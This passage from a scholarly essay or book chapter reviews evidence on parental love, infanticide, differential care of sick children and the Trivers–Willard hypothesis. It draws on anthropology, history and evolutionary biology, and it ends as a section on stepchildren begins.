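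Written records of parents' grief are much older than this. Around AD 90 the Greek writer Plutarch wrote to his wife after their two-year-old daughter Timoxena died, recalling how she used to ask her nurse to offer the breast to her toys. He praised his wife for mourning with restraint, and noted that custom did not allow the usual funeral offerings for children who died so young. Someone who knew only the custom might have concluded that Greeks did not mourn small children. In Egypt and Syria in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when plague was killing large numbers of children, Muslim scholars wrote treatises to console bereaved parents, which is the opposite of what Stone's argument would lead us to expect.

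### Child burials

Graves provide the only evidence from most of human history. In *Earliest known human burial in Africa* (2021), Martinón-Torres and colleagues described a child of two and a half to three years buried about 78,000 years ago in Panga ya Saidi, a cave in Kenya. The child had been laid on one side with the legs drawn up. The team inferred from the position of the bones that the upper body had been wrapped and the head had rested on a support that later decayed.

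About 31,000 years ago, at Krems-Wachtberg in Austria, people buried two newborns with ivory beads under a mammoth's shoulder blade. Teschler-Nicola and colleagues (2020) used ancient DNA to show that the newborns were identical twins. Their teeth showed that one had outlived the other by about 50 days, so someone had reopened the grave to put the brothers together. A third infant buried nearby was a more distant relative.

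These are probably exceptional cases. Infants are missing from many ancient cemeteries, and people may have buried them elsewhere or with less care. Even an elaborate grave could reflect rank or fear of the dead more than love. But the twins died too young to have earned standing of their own, and the trouble people took over the second burial is hard to explain if nobody cared about them.

### Child death in a Brazilian shantytown

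The strongest modern evidence that parental love depends on circumstances comes from the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who published *Death Without Weeping* in 1992. She first lived in the Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in northeast Brazil, as a Peace Corps volunteer. More than 350 babies died there in 1965, during a drought. *To Live And Die in Shantytown* (Scheper-Hughes, 1990) reported that the average woman had 9.5 pregnancies, 1.5 stillbirths and 3.5 children who died, so at least 44 percent of children born alive died.

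That is close to the usual rate of child death in the past. Volk and Atkinson (2013) surveyed historical populations and hunter-gatherers and estimated that about 27 percent of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. For medieval England, Works in Progress gives 25 percent in the first year and another 15 percent by age ten. If high mortality makes parents withhold love, the effect should have been visible in the Alto.

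Scheper-Hughes thought that mothers nurtured infants who seemed likely to live and stepped back from those who seemed born "waiting to die". Sugar, salt and water could save a child with diarrhoea, but in *Mother love*, Scheper-Hughes (1994) recalled that it was harder to enlist the help of a mother who thought the child ill-fated. She learned to ask first whether a child was worth keeping, and to keep her distance if the answer was no. People especially feared a set of symptoms called child sickness, and believed that a baby who survived it would be badly damaged. She accepted that custom forbade tears, because a mother's tears were thought to wet the dead child's wings and stop it flying to heaven, but she denied that the custom hid grief. She saw women shrug, say that it was better for the baby to die than for either of them, and soon become pregnant again.

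She did not claim that these women were incapable of love. A baby who recovered unexpectedly could win "grateful joy and deep lasting affection" from the mother who had given it up. Her landlady, Nailza, could hardly remember most of her dead infants, but at night she talked to a photograph of Joana, who had lived past her first birthday. Nailza had expected Joana to live and had let herself love her.

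*Cumbered Cries* (Nations, Corlis and Feitosa 2015) is the fullest reply. It draws on interviews in the neighbouring region of Ceará, mostly from 1979 to 1989, including 58 narratives of child death. The 51 mothers in this group (a few were grandmothers or adoptive carers) had lost 103 children under five. Nations spoke with them privately, in the rooms where they slept. When a doctor told one woman to burn her dead baby's blankets, she hid them in a box in the yard and went out every day to smell them and cry. Custom kept mothers away from funerals. Families saved their dead children's photographs and clothes. Fathers sold the bicycles they rode to work, and mothers their sewing machines, to buy medicine for sick children.

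This is good evidence that an outsider can infer little about grief from dry eyes or a mother's absence, but weaker evidence that a community-wide tendency to neglect "never existed". The mothers who described their loss over several sessions may have been those who felt it most, and few people would tell an interviewer that they had let a child die. Nations and colleagues themselves cite a study from Ceará in which mothers described 27 of 127 dead infants as "doomed" and refused hospital care for them. But parents had other reasons to avoid hospitals, where staff sometimes barred mothers from the ward and kept the bodies of the dead.

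Nations and colleagues also cite the fall in infant mortality in the northeast, from 97.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 2010. They know of no programme in that period that tried to change mothers' attitudes, but oral rehydration and primary care programmes did reach poor families. This shows that poverty and disease caused most of the deaths. It does not settle the dispute about mothers' feelings, because Scheper-Hughes holds that mothers attach later when they expect a child to die, so safer conditions would change their attitudes without any such programme.

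In a comment on the article, Maya Mayblin, an anthropologist who has worked in the region, agreed that Scheper-Hughes had misread the funerals but doubted that this was enough to discredit her whole argument. Another commentator, Sarah Pinto, asked whether a mother's account of seeking treatment is the same kind of evidence as her actions towards a child who is still alive. Scheper-Hughes had watched mothers with living infants, while Nations had mainly collected memories of dead ones, in a different state with a different history, so both could be largely right about the people they knew. In *Tired of Weeping* (2004), the anthropologist Jónína Einarsdóttir described mothers in Guinea-Bissau who also lost many children but grieved deeply for them, so high mortality does not by itself produce detachment.

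### Attachment across societies

Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries and found that they tended to respond to a crying baby in the same way, by picking it up, holding it and talking to it. In a survey of ethnographic records, Rosenblatt and colleagues (1976) found reports of people crying after a death in 72 of the 73 societies with enough information to judge. Neither study measures parental love directly, since a mother may pick up a baby to stop the noise and the second study covers deaths of all kinds. But both results would be surprising if culture alone decided what people feel.

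Parents' bodies also change. Hoekzema and colleagues (2017) scanned first-time mothers before and after pregnancy and found lasting reductions of grey matter in regions involved in understanding other people. Mothers with larger reductions reported stronger attachment to their babies. Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 men in the Philippines and found that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers, and was lowest in fathers who spent the most time on childcare.

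These changes prepare parents to bond but do not guarantee that they will, or when. Robson and Kumar (1980) asked British mothers how they felt when they first held their baby. About 40 percent of first-time mothers recalled mainly indifference, although most felt affection within a week. These women lived in a rich country with low infant mortality, so delayed affection is not limited to the poor or to the past. In the Alto, affection could take much longer to develop, and some infants died before it did.

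### Most parents and every parent

Historians still accept part of Ariès's argument. *Concepts of Childhood* (2011), a survey of the field, agrees with him that the modern sentimental concept of the child took shape in seventeenth-century England and spread in the eighteenth century, along with children's books, clothes and furniture. These changes in how people thought about childhood and what they bought for it do not show that earlier parents loved their children less, and the claim that parental love itself is modern has failed.

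Most parents in every known society probably form strong attachments to the children they raise. For ordinary people before about 1500, this is partly an inference from thin records and from what parents do wherever anyone has observed them. Attachment is a tendency that poverty, illness, custom or a parent's temperament can weaken or delay, and parents can be attached to their children without showing grief in ways that outsiders recognise.

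Not every parent loves every child. Josselin mourned Mary far more than his newborn son, and Nailza remembered Joana and forgot the others. Parents seem to grow more attached to a child as it gets older and as they become more confident that it will live. Biologists expect this, because an older child is more likely to survive to reproduce, but it would also happen if people became fonder of those they had cared for longer. Either way, parents could have an evolved disposition to love their children and still give up on a newborn, or even kill it, and go on to raise its brothers and sisters devotedly.

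## Infanticide, child condition and parental resources

Infanticide could be consistent with kin selection, even though only an identical twin is a closer relative than one's own child. Selection could have favoured a readiness to give up on some newborns if parents who did so could do more for their other children and raised more of them in the end. The practice is too common to dismiss as an aberration. Brewis, in *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide*, judges it close to universal across cultures, though some societies practise it far more than others.

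### When selection favours withholding care

An individual's reproductive value is the number of offspring it can still expect to have. If we assume that all children who reach adulthood have equal prospects, we can count surviving children instead. Let *B* be the amount by which a parent's care raises the newborn's chance of reaching adulthood, and *C* the number of other surviving children, present and future, that the parent can expect to lose by giving that care. Since a mother is equally related to all her children, *r* cancels out of Hamilton's rule, and selection favours care when *B* > *C*. For a man who is sure that his other children are his but only partly confident about the newborn, the condition is *pB* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that he is the newborn's father.

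Suppose a foraging woman gives birth while she is still nursing a two-year-old. The newborn has a 0.4 chance of reaching adulthood with her care and no chance without it. Sharing her milk between them lowers the older child's chance from 0.7 to 0.5. It also delays her next pregnancies, so she can expect to raise 1.7 later children instead of 2.0. *B* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. She can expect 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.7 = 2.6 surviving children if she rears the newborn and 0.7 + 2.0 = 2.7 if she does not, so selection would slightly favour giving the newborn up.

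These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time yields the main predictions.

| Situation | *B* | Loss to older child | Loss of later children | *C* | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young mother, no help | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | giving up |
| Young mother, relatives help feed the older child | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | rearing |
| Mother near the end of her fertile years, no help | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | rearing |
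| The same older mother, sickly newborn | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | giving up |

In the third case, a husband who thought there was a 50% chance that he was the father would have a *pB* of 0.2, below 0.3, so selection would favour care by the wife but not by the husband.

The same rule applies to abandonment. If a foundling home or a childless neighbour gives an abandoned baby a 0.1 chance of survival, parental care raises that chance by only 0.3. The young mother with helpful relatives would then have more surviving children, on average, if she abandoned the baby.

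The rule also predicts that parents who give up a child will do so early. *Evolutionary psychological perspectives on filicide are applicable in modern-day Norway* gives three reasons: the youngest children need the most care, a child's reproductive value rises as it approaches maturity, and a parent whose prospects are bad saves more by stopping sooner. According to Brewis, among people who openly accept infanticide, the killing almost always happens within a day or two of birth, and hardly ever after about two years. She stresses a cultural reason, that many peoples do not count a newborn as a person until it has passed some age or ceremony. The two explanations may describe the same thing, since a people that often has to give up newborns has a motive to delay recognising them as persons.

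### The reasons people give

Daly and Wilson tested the predictions in *A sociobiological analysis of human infanticide* (1984). They used a standard sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographic reports indexed by topic. Ethnographers mentioned infanticide in 39 of the societies and described the circumstances in 35. Daly and Wilson counted 112 such circumstances and checked how many fell into the three classes that the theory predicts.

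| Class | Circumstances, with the number of societies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful or wrong paternity | Mostly adultery (15) | 20 |
| Poor child quality | Child deformed or very ill (21) | 21 |
| Lack of means to raise the child | Twins (14), unmarried mother (14), birth too soon or family too large (11), no man to support the mother (6), mother dead (6), economic hardship (3), others | 56 |
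| None of these | Various, including the killing of daughters | 15 |

Of the 112 reasons, 97 (87 percent) fitted the theory. This percentage doesn't show how many babies died for each reason, and it leaves out the babies that parents kept. If people in a society say they kill deformed infants but usually raise them, the society still counts in favour of the theory.

The classes are also broad. Almost any misfortune at a birth makes a child harder to raise, so the third class could include reasons unrelated to resources. Unmarried mothers are the clearest example, because they may lack a man's help but may also face punishment and disgrace. In *Sacrificed for Honor* (1993), the historian David Kertzer described how authorities in much of nineteenth-century Italy pressed unmarried mothers to hand their babies to foundling homes, whatever the women wanted. Daly and Wilson could reply that disgrace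 ruins a woman's chances of marriage and so raises *C*. But if every social penalty counts toward *C*, the theory explains the mother's response to the penalty but not why anyone imposed it.

Still, some reasons would not have fitted the theory. Parents might have killed healthy children to limit family size when they could easily feed them, given up a seven-year-old to save a newborn, or killed a legitimate child and kept an adulterous one. The sample contains few such reports. The people who recorded the reasons also did not get them from the theory. According to *Attitudes to and incidence of infanticide* (Macfarlane 2002), the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck listed most of the same reasons in an early twentieth-century survey: illegitimacy, the mother's death, deformity, disease, twins and the trouble of rearing. He also listed children whom people thought unlucky "for some reason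 or other", which no theory of parental investment predicts unless the bad omen is something like a difficult birth.

It is harder to judge whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Brewis notes that infanticide is rarely public, parents may not admit to it, and few researchers study it systematically. Ethnographers often heard a rule ("we kill one of a pair of twins") from people who had never had to apply it. Brewis also notes that women who give birth alone or nearly alone have more freedom to decide whether a newborn counts as defective. A mother who could not cope might therefore say that the baby was deformed, because her neighbours accepted that reason. Such false reports would move cases between the second and third classes, both of which the theory predicts, but they could also hide motives that it does not predict.

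Brewis herself thinks that evolutionary accounts treat culture as secondary, although it determines which infants may be killed and when. Culture clearly matters, since some societies kill twins or infants with a particular birth defect, while others celebrate them. The rule can explain why people single out twins so often, but not why a particular society does.

Brewis also describes an older theory that infanticide keeps a population within its food supply. Under that theory, it should not matter much whose baby dies, and parents would sometimes have to give up a child they could raise, for the good of their neighbours. She concludes that the interests of individuals and families better explain the limited data available. Among the Netsilik Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, for example, the nuclear family made the decision.

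### Mothers' age, birth spacing and absent fathers

Birth records are better evidence than lists of reasons for infanticide because they include the babies that parents kept. In 1984, Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy published records they had collected from women of the Ayoreo, a people of the Gran Chaco in South America. More than a third of the births had ended in infanticide. The proportion was highest among the youngest mothers, who often had no settled marriage, and fell steeply with the mother's age. Women who had given up several newborns when young later raised other children devotedly.

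Daly and Wilson (1988), in *Homicide*, found the same pattern in Canadian police records, where the killings were crimes and extremely rare. Unmarried women had about 12 percent of the babies born between 1977 and 1983 but committed more than half of the maternal infanticides known to police. Young mothers were more likely than older ones to kill their babies whether or not they were married, so marital status alone does not explain the effect of age. The risk that a genetic parent would kill a child was greatest in the first year and fell with the child's age. This decline is weak support on its own, because babies are also easier to kill than teenagers.

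Police records may exaggerate the share of unmarried mothers. A married woman can more easily pass off a killing as a stillbirth, and the authorities may not look closely. Human Progress' *Grim Old Days*, which summarises Anne-Marie Kilday's history of infanticide in Britain, says that the law often pursued unmarried mothers there while neglecting married offenders and male accomplices. Such bias could explain part of the Canadian difference, but it could explain all of it only if police were about seven times as likely to detect a killing by an unmarried mother as one by a married mother.

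The effect of birth spacing on infanticide is hard to study because few records of killings give the date of the previous birth. In *Nisa* (1981), Marjorie Shostak's life story of a !Kung woman of the Kalahari, Nisa remembered her mother saying that she would bury a newborn son so that Nisa could go on nursing. Nisa begged her to keep him, and he lived. This is a small child's memory, and her mother may only have wanted to shame her out of nursing. *Risk Factors for Infant Homicide in the United States* (Overpeck et al., 1998) covers 2,776 infants who died by homicide between 1983 and 1991. The risk for a second or later child of a mother under 17 was about eleven times that for the first child of a mother aged 25 or more. Mothers under 17 with two or more children have had them close together, but they are also likely to be poor, and some of the killers were boyfriends or other men. The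 figure therefore does not isolate the effect of spacing or of the mother's own choices.

Evolutionary explanations and explanations based on poverty alone both predict more infanticide among the poor, so finding it does not favour either. They differ in which children of poor parents they predict will die. Adultery was among the most common reasons for infanticide in the 1984 survey, and it has no obvious connection with poverty. In the Brazilian shantytown where Scheper-Hughes worked, nearly everyone was poor, yet mothers gave up on some infants and fought for others. By contrast, married couples in nineteenth-century Milan left thousands of legitimate babies at the foundling home and later reclaimed some of them, which looks like a response to hard times in which the particular child mattered little.

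The fall in infanticide also suggests that it depends heavily on circumstances. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* attributes the fall to contraception, abortion and institutions that take in unwanted children, all of which let parents stop investing without killing. Rebecca Wilson and colleagues (2020), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the homicide rate on the day of birth was two-thirds lower in 2008–2017 than in 1989–1998, before American states began to let parents surrender newborns legally and anonymously. The later rate was still at least five times the rate at any other time of life.

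Recent evidence on neonaticide, the killing of a baby on its first day, fits the theory less well. Anne Tursz and Jon Cook (2011) examined court files from three French regions for 1996 to 2000 rather than official death statistics, which missed most cases. They could identify 17 of the mothers, whose median age was 26. More than half lived with the baby's father, and two-thirds had jobs. A third already had at least three children, and nearly all had hidden the pregnancy. Seventeen women are too few to overturn the Canadian pattern, and women with several children may have had their own reasons to fear another. But these mothers were not typically young, poor or living apart from the father, and a woman who hides her pregnancy also cuts herself off from help that would make the child easier to raise.

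Some killings have little to do with prospects of any kind. *How Does Economic Inequality Affect Infanticide Rates?* notes that perpetrators often suffer from mental illness, including schizophrenia and postpartum psychosis. In the psychiatrist Phillip Resnick's case reviews of 1969 and 1970, mothers who killed an older child were often psychotic or severely depressed, while those who killed on the first day seldom were. The rule is a plausible account of the first-day killings at most. Selection cannot have favoured a psychotic mother's killing of a healthy four-year-old, because it destroys years of investment.

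### Sick and disabled children

Hardly any parents in rich countries kill a child, so researchers there study smaller differences in care. Janet Mann (1992), in *Nurturance or Negligence*, observed seven pairs of very premature twins at home with their mothers. Twins share a mother, a home and an age, so comparing them controls for most differences between families. At four months, about half the mothers gave more positive attention to the healthier twin, and at eight months all seven did.

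If each mother were equally likely to favour either twin, all seven would favour the healthier one in only 1 in 128 such studies, so chance is not a good explanation, even with this small sample. But seven families from one place are not enough to tell how common the preference is, and none of the mothers abandoned the weaker twin. Healthier babies may also get more attention because they smile and respond more. On Mann's view, that responsiveness would be a cue for investment, but mothers would also give these babies more attention if people simply enjoyed playing with a responsive baby.

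Having two babies at once may reduce what each receives. *Maternal behavior toward premature twins* compared 8 premature twins with 22 premature single babies of similar weight and gestational age. Mothers of twins started fewer interactions with each baby, and talked to and held them less. At 18 months the twins averaged 103.6 on a test of mental development and the single babies 119.4, but with so few twins, one or two struggling families could produce much of the gap. *Maternal Psychological Distress and Mother–Infant Relationship*, a study of 236 mothers of premature infants, found that mothers of twins and other multiples were more anxious and depressed, yet had more positive home environments at six months. So the extra load strains mothers, but it does not reliably lead them to provide less.

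Under the decision rule, a sick child should sometimes get more care than a healthy one, because an extra hour may help the sick child more when the healthy one would do well anyway. Suppose that in a family with good food and doctors, extra care raises a frail baby's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.9 and a healthy baby's only from 0.95 to 0.98. The frail baby should get the care. In a destitute family, the same care might raise the frail baby's chance from 0.1 to 0.15 and the healthy baby's from 0.5 to 0.7, so the healthy baby should get it.

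Daphne Bugental and David Beaulieu tested this in *Contingent Parental Investment* (2008). As they predicted, mothers with few resources invested more in low-risk infants, while mothers with more resources invested more in high-risk infants, such as those born prematurely. Studies of siblings support this finding. In *Is Biology Destiny?* (2012), Amy Hsin used American time diaries to compare siblings who differed in birth weight. On average, parents showed no preference, but less-educated mothers spent more time with the heavier child and better-educated mothers spent more with the lighter one. Brandon Restrepo (2016) found a similar split in how much mothers invested in children's learning.

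This evidence is stronger than the list of reasons for infanticide because the theory predicts a reversal, and few rival explanations do so without extra assumptions. Poverty alone would lower care for all the children in a family. But education is not the same as resources. Better-educated mothers may know more about what helps a small baby, or may have absorbed a norm that parents should make up for disadvantage.

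Many parents also give a great deal of care to children who will probably never have children themselves, which makes *B* in Hamilton's rule close to zero. They give up jobs to look after a child with severe disabilities, sometimes for decades. Such care began long before modern medicine. In 2024 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues described an ear bone from a Neanderthal child found at Cova Negra in Spain. Its malformations suggest Down syndrome and would have caused deafness and severe vertigo, yet the child lived to at least six. The mother could hardly have kept the child alive alone while foraging, so others in the group probably helped.

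A defender of the theory could argue, perhaps rightly, that such children were too rare for selection to shape a special response to them. But the defender would then be conceding that once parents are attached to a child, their care no longer depends much on its reproductive prospects. These parents are responding to the child they know, as we would expect on the proxy view.

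## The Trivers–Willard hypothesis about sons and daughters

The killing of daughters fell outside Daly and Wilson's three classes of reasons for infanticide. Parents are equally related to their sons and daughters. Every child has one mother and one father, so where the sexes are equally common, sons and daughters leave the same number of offspring on average. But Trivers and Willard (1973) argued in *Natural Selection of Parental Ability to Vary the Sex Ratio of Offspring* that this equality need not hold within a particular family. They proposed that selection leads parents in good condition to favour sons and parents in poor condition to favour daughters.

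### The argument and its assumptions

Trivers and Willard began with animals such as caribou, in which the strongest males keep others from mating. They assumed that a mother in good condition raises young in good condition, and that the young keep this advantage as adults. They also assumed that condition affects a male's reproduction more than a female's, because a strong male can father many calves, while a strong female bears only somewhat more than a weak one.

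Suppose half the mothers in a population are in good condition and half in poor condition, and all have equal numbers of sons and daughters.

| Mother's condition | Young per son | Young per daughter | Grandchildren from four sons | Grandchildren from four daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.0 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Poor | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

Sons and daughters must both average 2 young. But a mother in good condition gains 0.8 grandchildren by having a son instead of a daughter, and a mother in poor condition loses 0.8. The gain shrinks as more mothers adjust the sex of their young to their condition. If every strong mother bore only sons and every weak mother only daughters, all the males would be strong, and they would average 1.8 young each. A strong mother would then do better with a daughter, so selection should not produce complete separation.

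For humans, Trivers and Willard substituted socioeconomic status for bodily condition. The argument still works if a rich man has more children than his sister and a poor woman has more than her brother, which tends to happen where women marry men of higher status. They acknowledged that human fathers help raise their children, which reduces the differences between men in how many they have and so weakens the assumption that status affects men's reproduction more than women's.

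Trivers and Willard also expected parents in good condition to favour sons in the care they give after birth. This is harder to derive because, as with sick and healthy children, what matters is how much the help adds. In the table, raising a son from poor to good condition adds 2 young, while doing the same for a daughter adds only 0.4. If rich and poor parents could both provide that improvement, both should favour sons. Poor parents should favour daughters only if the help they can give is too little to make a son competitive but enough to benefit a daughter. The prediction about births does not need this extra assumption.

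### Societies in which women marry up

Dickemann (1979) applied the hypothesis to female infanticide in northern India, imperial China and medieval Europe. Women in these societies often married into higher-ranking families and brought a dowry. Sons of the highest families could take wives and concubines from below, but their sisters had nobody above them to marry. British officials in nineteenth-century India reported that some of the top-ranking clans, such as the Jhareja Rajputs of Gujarat, raised hardly any daughters.

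The hypothesis predicts that the richest families would kill daughters, which is otherwise surprising because they could most easily have fed a girl. It fits poor families less well, because having less reason to kill daughters is not the same as favouring them over sons. A family that cared only about its wealth and honour might also have killed daughters to avoid a ruinous dowry or the disgrace of an unmarried woman. Dickemann's pattern therefore does not show that parents have an evolved tendency to respond to their own rank.

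The best-known case of poor parents favouring daughters is the Mukogodo of Kenya, former foragers who took up herding in the early twentieth century. Mukogodo men struggled to get the livestock they needed to marry, while Mukogodo women could marry into neighbouring groups, which were richer and looked down on the Mukogodo. In 1986 the anthropologist Lee Cronk counted 98 girls and 66 boys under five. Parents also took daughters to the clinic more often than sons and nursed them for longer. Yet most mothers told him they preferred sons. If this treatment is a response to daughters' better prospects, it does not depend on parents being aware that they favour daughters.

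Chance would produce so few boys in fewer than 1 in 200 groups of this size, but anthropologists have many small societies to choose from. Cronk (1991), in *Preferential parental investment*, called favouritism towards daughters unusual but listed other possible cases, including the Cheyenne and the Herero of southern Africa. He also considered rival explanations, one of which is that parents could favour daughters for the income, since a Mukogodo bride brings her parents livestock.

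Bereczkei and Dunbar (1997) compared Hungarian Roma with the Hungarians living alongside them. The Roma invested more in daughters on four measures: the sex ratio at birth, the frequency of abortion, the length of breastfeeding and the length of schooling. Some Roma women married into the wealthier Hungarian population, and the difference in investment matched the number of descendants that parents in each population could expect through sons and through daughters. This is among the strongest evidence for the hypothesis in humans, because the four measures agree and the researchers checked the expected numbers of descendants instead of assuming them. But Roma and other Hungarians differ in many ways besides wealth, and a comparison of two groups cannot isolate the effect of status.

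The last assumption is also plausible in societies where rich men have several wives. *Socioeconomic status determines sex-dependent survival of human offspring*, a study of one such population in Ghana, found that household wealth affected the sex ratio and had different effects on the survival and weight of boys and girls. The fieldworkers visited once a year and first saw the children at an average age of six months, so the sex ratio they recorded could reflect early deaths rather than the ratio at birth.

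### Sex ratios at birth in modern populations

About 105 or 106 boys are born for every 100 girls, so about 51 percent of newborns are male. Researchers looking for a Trivers–Willard effect test whether that percentage rises with the parents' status.

Some studies support the hypothesis. In *Partnership Status and the Human Sex Ratio at Birth*, Karen Norberg pooled 86,436 births from five American surveys. Women who lived with a partner before the conception or birth had 51.5 percent boys, compared with 49.9 percent for women who did not. The gap was larger when she compared siblings, so lasting differences between families do not explain it.

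Cameron and Dalerum (2009), in *A Trivers-Willard Effect in Contemporary Humans*, reported a far bigger effect among billionaires on the Forbes list, whose children were 60 percent sons. They also checked that billionaires' mothers had more grandchildren through sons than through daughters, which few such studies do. But Sebastian Schnettler, in *Revisiting a Sample of U.S. Billionaires*, showed that the result depends on which billionaires are included and on when the parents' condition is measured. The timing matters because a man who became rich at fifty usually had his children before that.

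The largest test, *Socioeconomic status and sex ratios at birth in Sweden* (Kolk and Schnettler, 2016), examined more than 3 million births between 1960 and 2007. It found no relationship between the sex of the child and any of six measures of status, including earnings, wealth, education and occupation, whether it compared different women or the same woman at different times. With so many births, a gap of even half a percentage point in the share of sons between the richest and poorest tenths would have been nearly four times its standard error. However, Sweden is fairly equal and has a generous welfare state, so its poorest mothers may not be in poor enough condition for an effect to appear.

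A null result is also weak evidence against the hypothesis where its assumptions fail. Sarkadi, Szász and Rosivall (2024), in *Socioeconomic status and sex ratio in the contemporary Hungarian population*, tested these assumptions in an online survey. Among 1,572 people who had probably finished having children, a better-off childhood did not increase men's number of children more than women's. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict a bias in modern Hungary, and the survey found none in the country as a whole. In Budapest, there was a tendency in the predicted direction when the researchers counted only siblings born close together in similar circumstances. Defenders can reply that the assumptions only had to hold among our ancestors, but this makes the hypothesis much harder to refute.

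In 2023 Valentin Thouzeau and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 821 tests from 87 human studies. They found better evidence for a bias at birth than for a bias in care, and Thouzeau called the birth bias "very small". They concluded that publication bias alone could not explain the results. *Are parents naturally biased towards their sons or daughters depending their conditions*, a summary from their institute, the Ecole Normale Supérieure, overstates these results by saying that they validate the hypothesis.

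But the studies averaged more than nine tests each, and a researcher who can choose among income, education, marriage and rank has many chances to find a positive result and emphasise it in print. Research on other primates also gives reason for caution. *Reconsidering the null hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of birth sex ratios in monkeys and apes, found that the difference between high-ranking and low-ranking mothers shrinks as samples get larger, as one would expect if small studies are published mainly when they find an effect.

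Even a real effect at birth might not be an adaptation. Male fetuses die more often than female ones, so hardship in pregnancy could lower the share of boys simply because boys are frailer. Trivers and Willard thought that selection had shaped this frailty to serve the mother's interests. Since both accounts predict fewer boys in hard times, birth records can hardly distinguish them.

Brendan Zietsch and colleagues doubted that human parents can adjust the sex of their children. They used the sexes of cousins to estimate the heritability of the tendency to have sons. According to Song (2024), the estimate did not differ significantly from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.00076 to 0.00196). Zietsch and colleagues concluded that the human sex ratio results from the random separation of X and Y chromosomes in sperm and from male and female embryos dying at different rates. Their finding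 does not rule out a mechanism that everyone shares, because heritability measures only differences between people.

### Investment after birth

Keller et al. (2001), in *The Trivers-Willard hypothesis of parental investment*, used time diaries and reports from the parents of 3,200 American children and found that higher-status parents did not invest more in sons, nor lower-status parents more in daughters. They suggested that selection may have tied only some kinds of investment to parental condition, such as protection and the sex ratio itself. After birth, they argued, parents should give each child whatever yields the largest extra gain in inclusive fitness. This argument is theoretically sound, but it removes most of what made the hypothesis's prediction about care distinctive.

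The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft (2005) found support for the hypothesis in schooling in the United States. High-status men's sons got more education than their daughters, while low-status men's daughters got more than their sons. But schooling depends on the child as well as the parents. If boys do worse than girls when they grow up poor, the same pattern would appear even if poor parents treated both alike.

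Kolk and Schnettler (2012), in *Parental Status and Gender Preferences for Children*, found that high-status Swedish parents were no more likely than others to have another child when they had few or no sons. Having another child is a crude measure of wanting a son, since a couple who would have liked one may still prefer a small family.

Results also vary with the kind of investment. Dougan, Costello and Buss (2026), in *Sex Biases in Patterns of Parental Investment*, analysed how 105 Michigan adults in their third year of marriage rated what each parent had done for them. Daughters had received more guidance about relationships, more protection and more material support. Sons had received more athletic training and more encouragement to compete, and their parents were more permissive about sex. The researchers had wrongly predicted that sons and daughters would receive equal protection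 and material support. Measuring only athletic training would suggest that parents favour sons, while measuring only material support would suggest that they favour daughters. A proper test of the hypothesis would have to add up everything parents give, but there is no agreed way to weigh an hour of coaching against a year of tuition.

In a *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis of parental favouritism covering more than 19,000 people, Alexander Jensen and McKell Jorgensen-Wells (2025) found that parents reported slightly favouring daughters. Parents also tended to favour conscientious and agreeable children, which may partly explain the preference for daughters if daughters are on average easier to get along with. The preference may also depend on which parent answers. *Sexual conflict and the Trivers-Willard hypothesis* (2018) describes an online experiment in which women preferred daughters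 and men preferred sons.

An average preference for daughters is not evidence for or against the Trivers–Willard hypothesis, which predicts how the preference changes with the parents' condition. Suppose researchers score favouritism so that positive numbers mean favouring daughters. An average of +2 could come from rich and poor parents both scoring +2, which contradicts the hypothesis, or from poor parents scoring +6 and equally numerous rich parents scoring −2, which supports it.

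### Son preference and its other causes

The largest differences in how parents treat sons and daughters mostly do not follow the predicted pattern. In *Son Preference and the Reproductive Behavior of Rural-Urban Migrant Women*, a survey of Chinese women who had moved from the countryside to cities, the sex ratio was 1.13 boys per girl among first children, 1.42 among second children, 1.81 among third children and 2.27 among the 183 fourth children. The normal ratio is about 1.06, and no known natural process produces such a steep rise. Many of these parents must have used ultrasound and abortion to avoid another daughter. Rural migrants are not usually among the rich in Chinese cities, so if anything the hypothesis predicts a bias towards daughters.

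Chinese families had other reasons to want a son. Sons traditionally carried on the family line, inherited the land and supported their parents in old age, while daughters joined their husbands' families. Such a preference can also persist after people move to another country. Mussino et al. (2018) cite evidence that Finnish immigrants in Sweden kept a preference for sons.

*Socioeconomic status influences sex ratios in a Chinese rural population* did find an association between status and sex ratio. It tested an extended version of the hypothesis, in which high-status parents consciously prefer sons and act on that preference, for example by abortion. But richer families may have wanted sons no more than poor families did, and simply found it easier to pay for a prenatal scan.

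Parents have also killed daughters where there was little difference in rank between families. In the 1920s the explorer Knud Rasmussen interviewed 18 Netsilik Inuit women who had borne 96 children, and learned that 38 of the children, all girls, had been killed. The usual explanation is that sons grew up to hunt for their ageing parents while daughters left to marry. Parents who reasoned this way might still have had more grandchildren, but they were responding to the value of a son's labour, which is not part of Trivers and Willard's argument.

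Support for the hypothesis in humans is weak at birth and mixed afterwards. It is strongest in societies where women clearly marry up, but economic motives would often lead parents there to favour the same sex. Little of this counts against kin selection itself, because parents are equally related to sons and daughters, and the hypothesis adds assumptions about mating that may not hold for people. The evidence does count against any strong version of the claim that human parents maximise fitness, since such parents should notice which sex has better prospects wherever the difference is large. The small effect at birth, if it is real, is not evidence about parents' motives, because it would happen in the womb, before most parents in history could know the child's sex.

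## Stepchildren and the Cinderella effect

Stepfamilies allow a more direct test of whether relatedness itself affects care, which differences in how parents treat their own children cannot show. A stepfather lives in the child's home and does much of what a father does, but his relatedness (*r*) to the child is zero. Daly and Wilson found that stepparents mistreat children more often than genetic parents do and named this the Cinderella effect. Researchers still disagree about its size and cause.

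### A parent's role without relatedness

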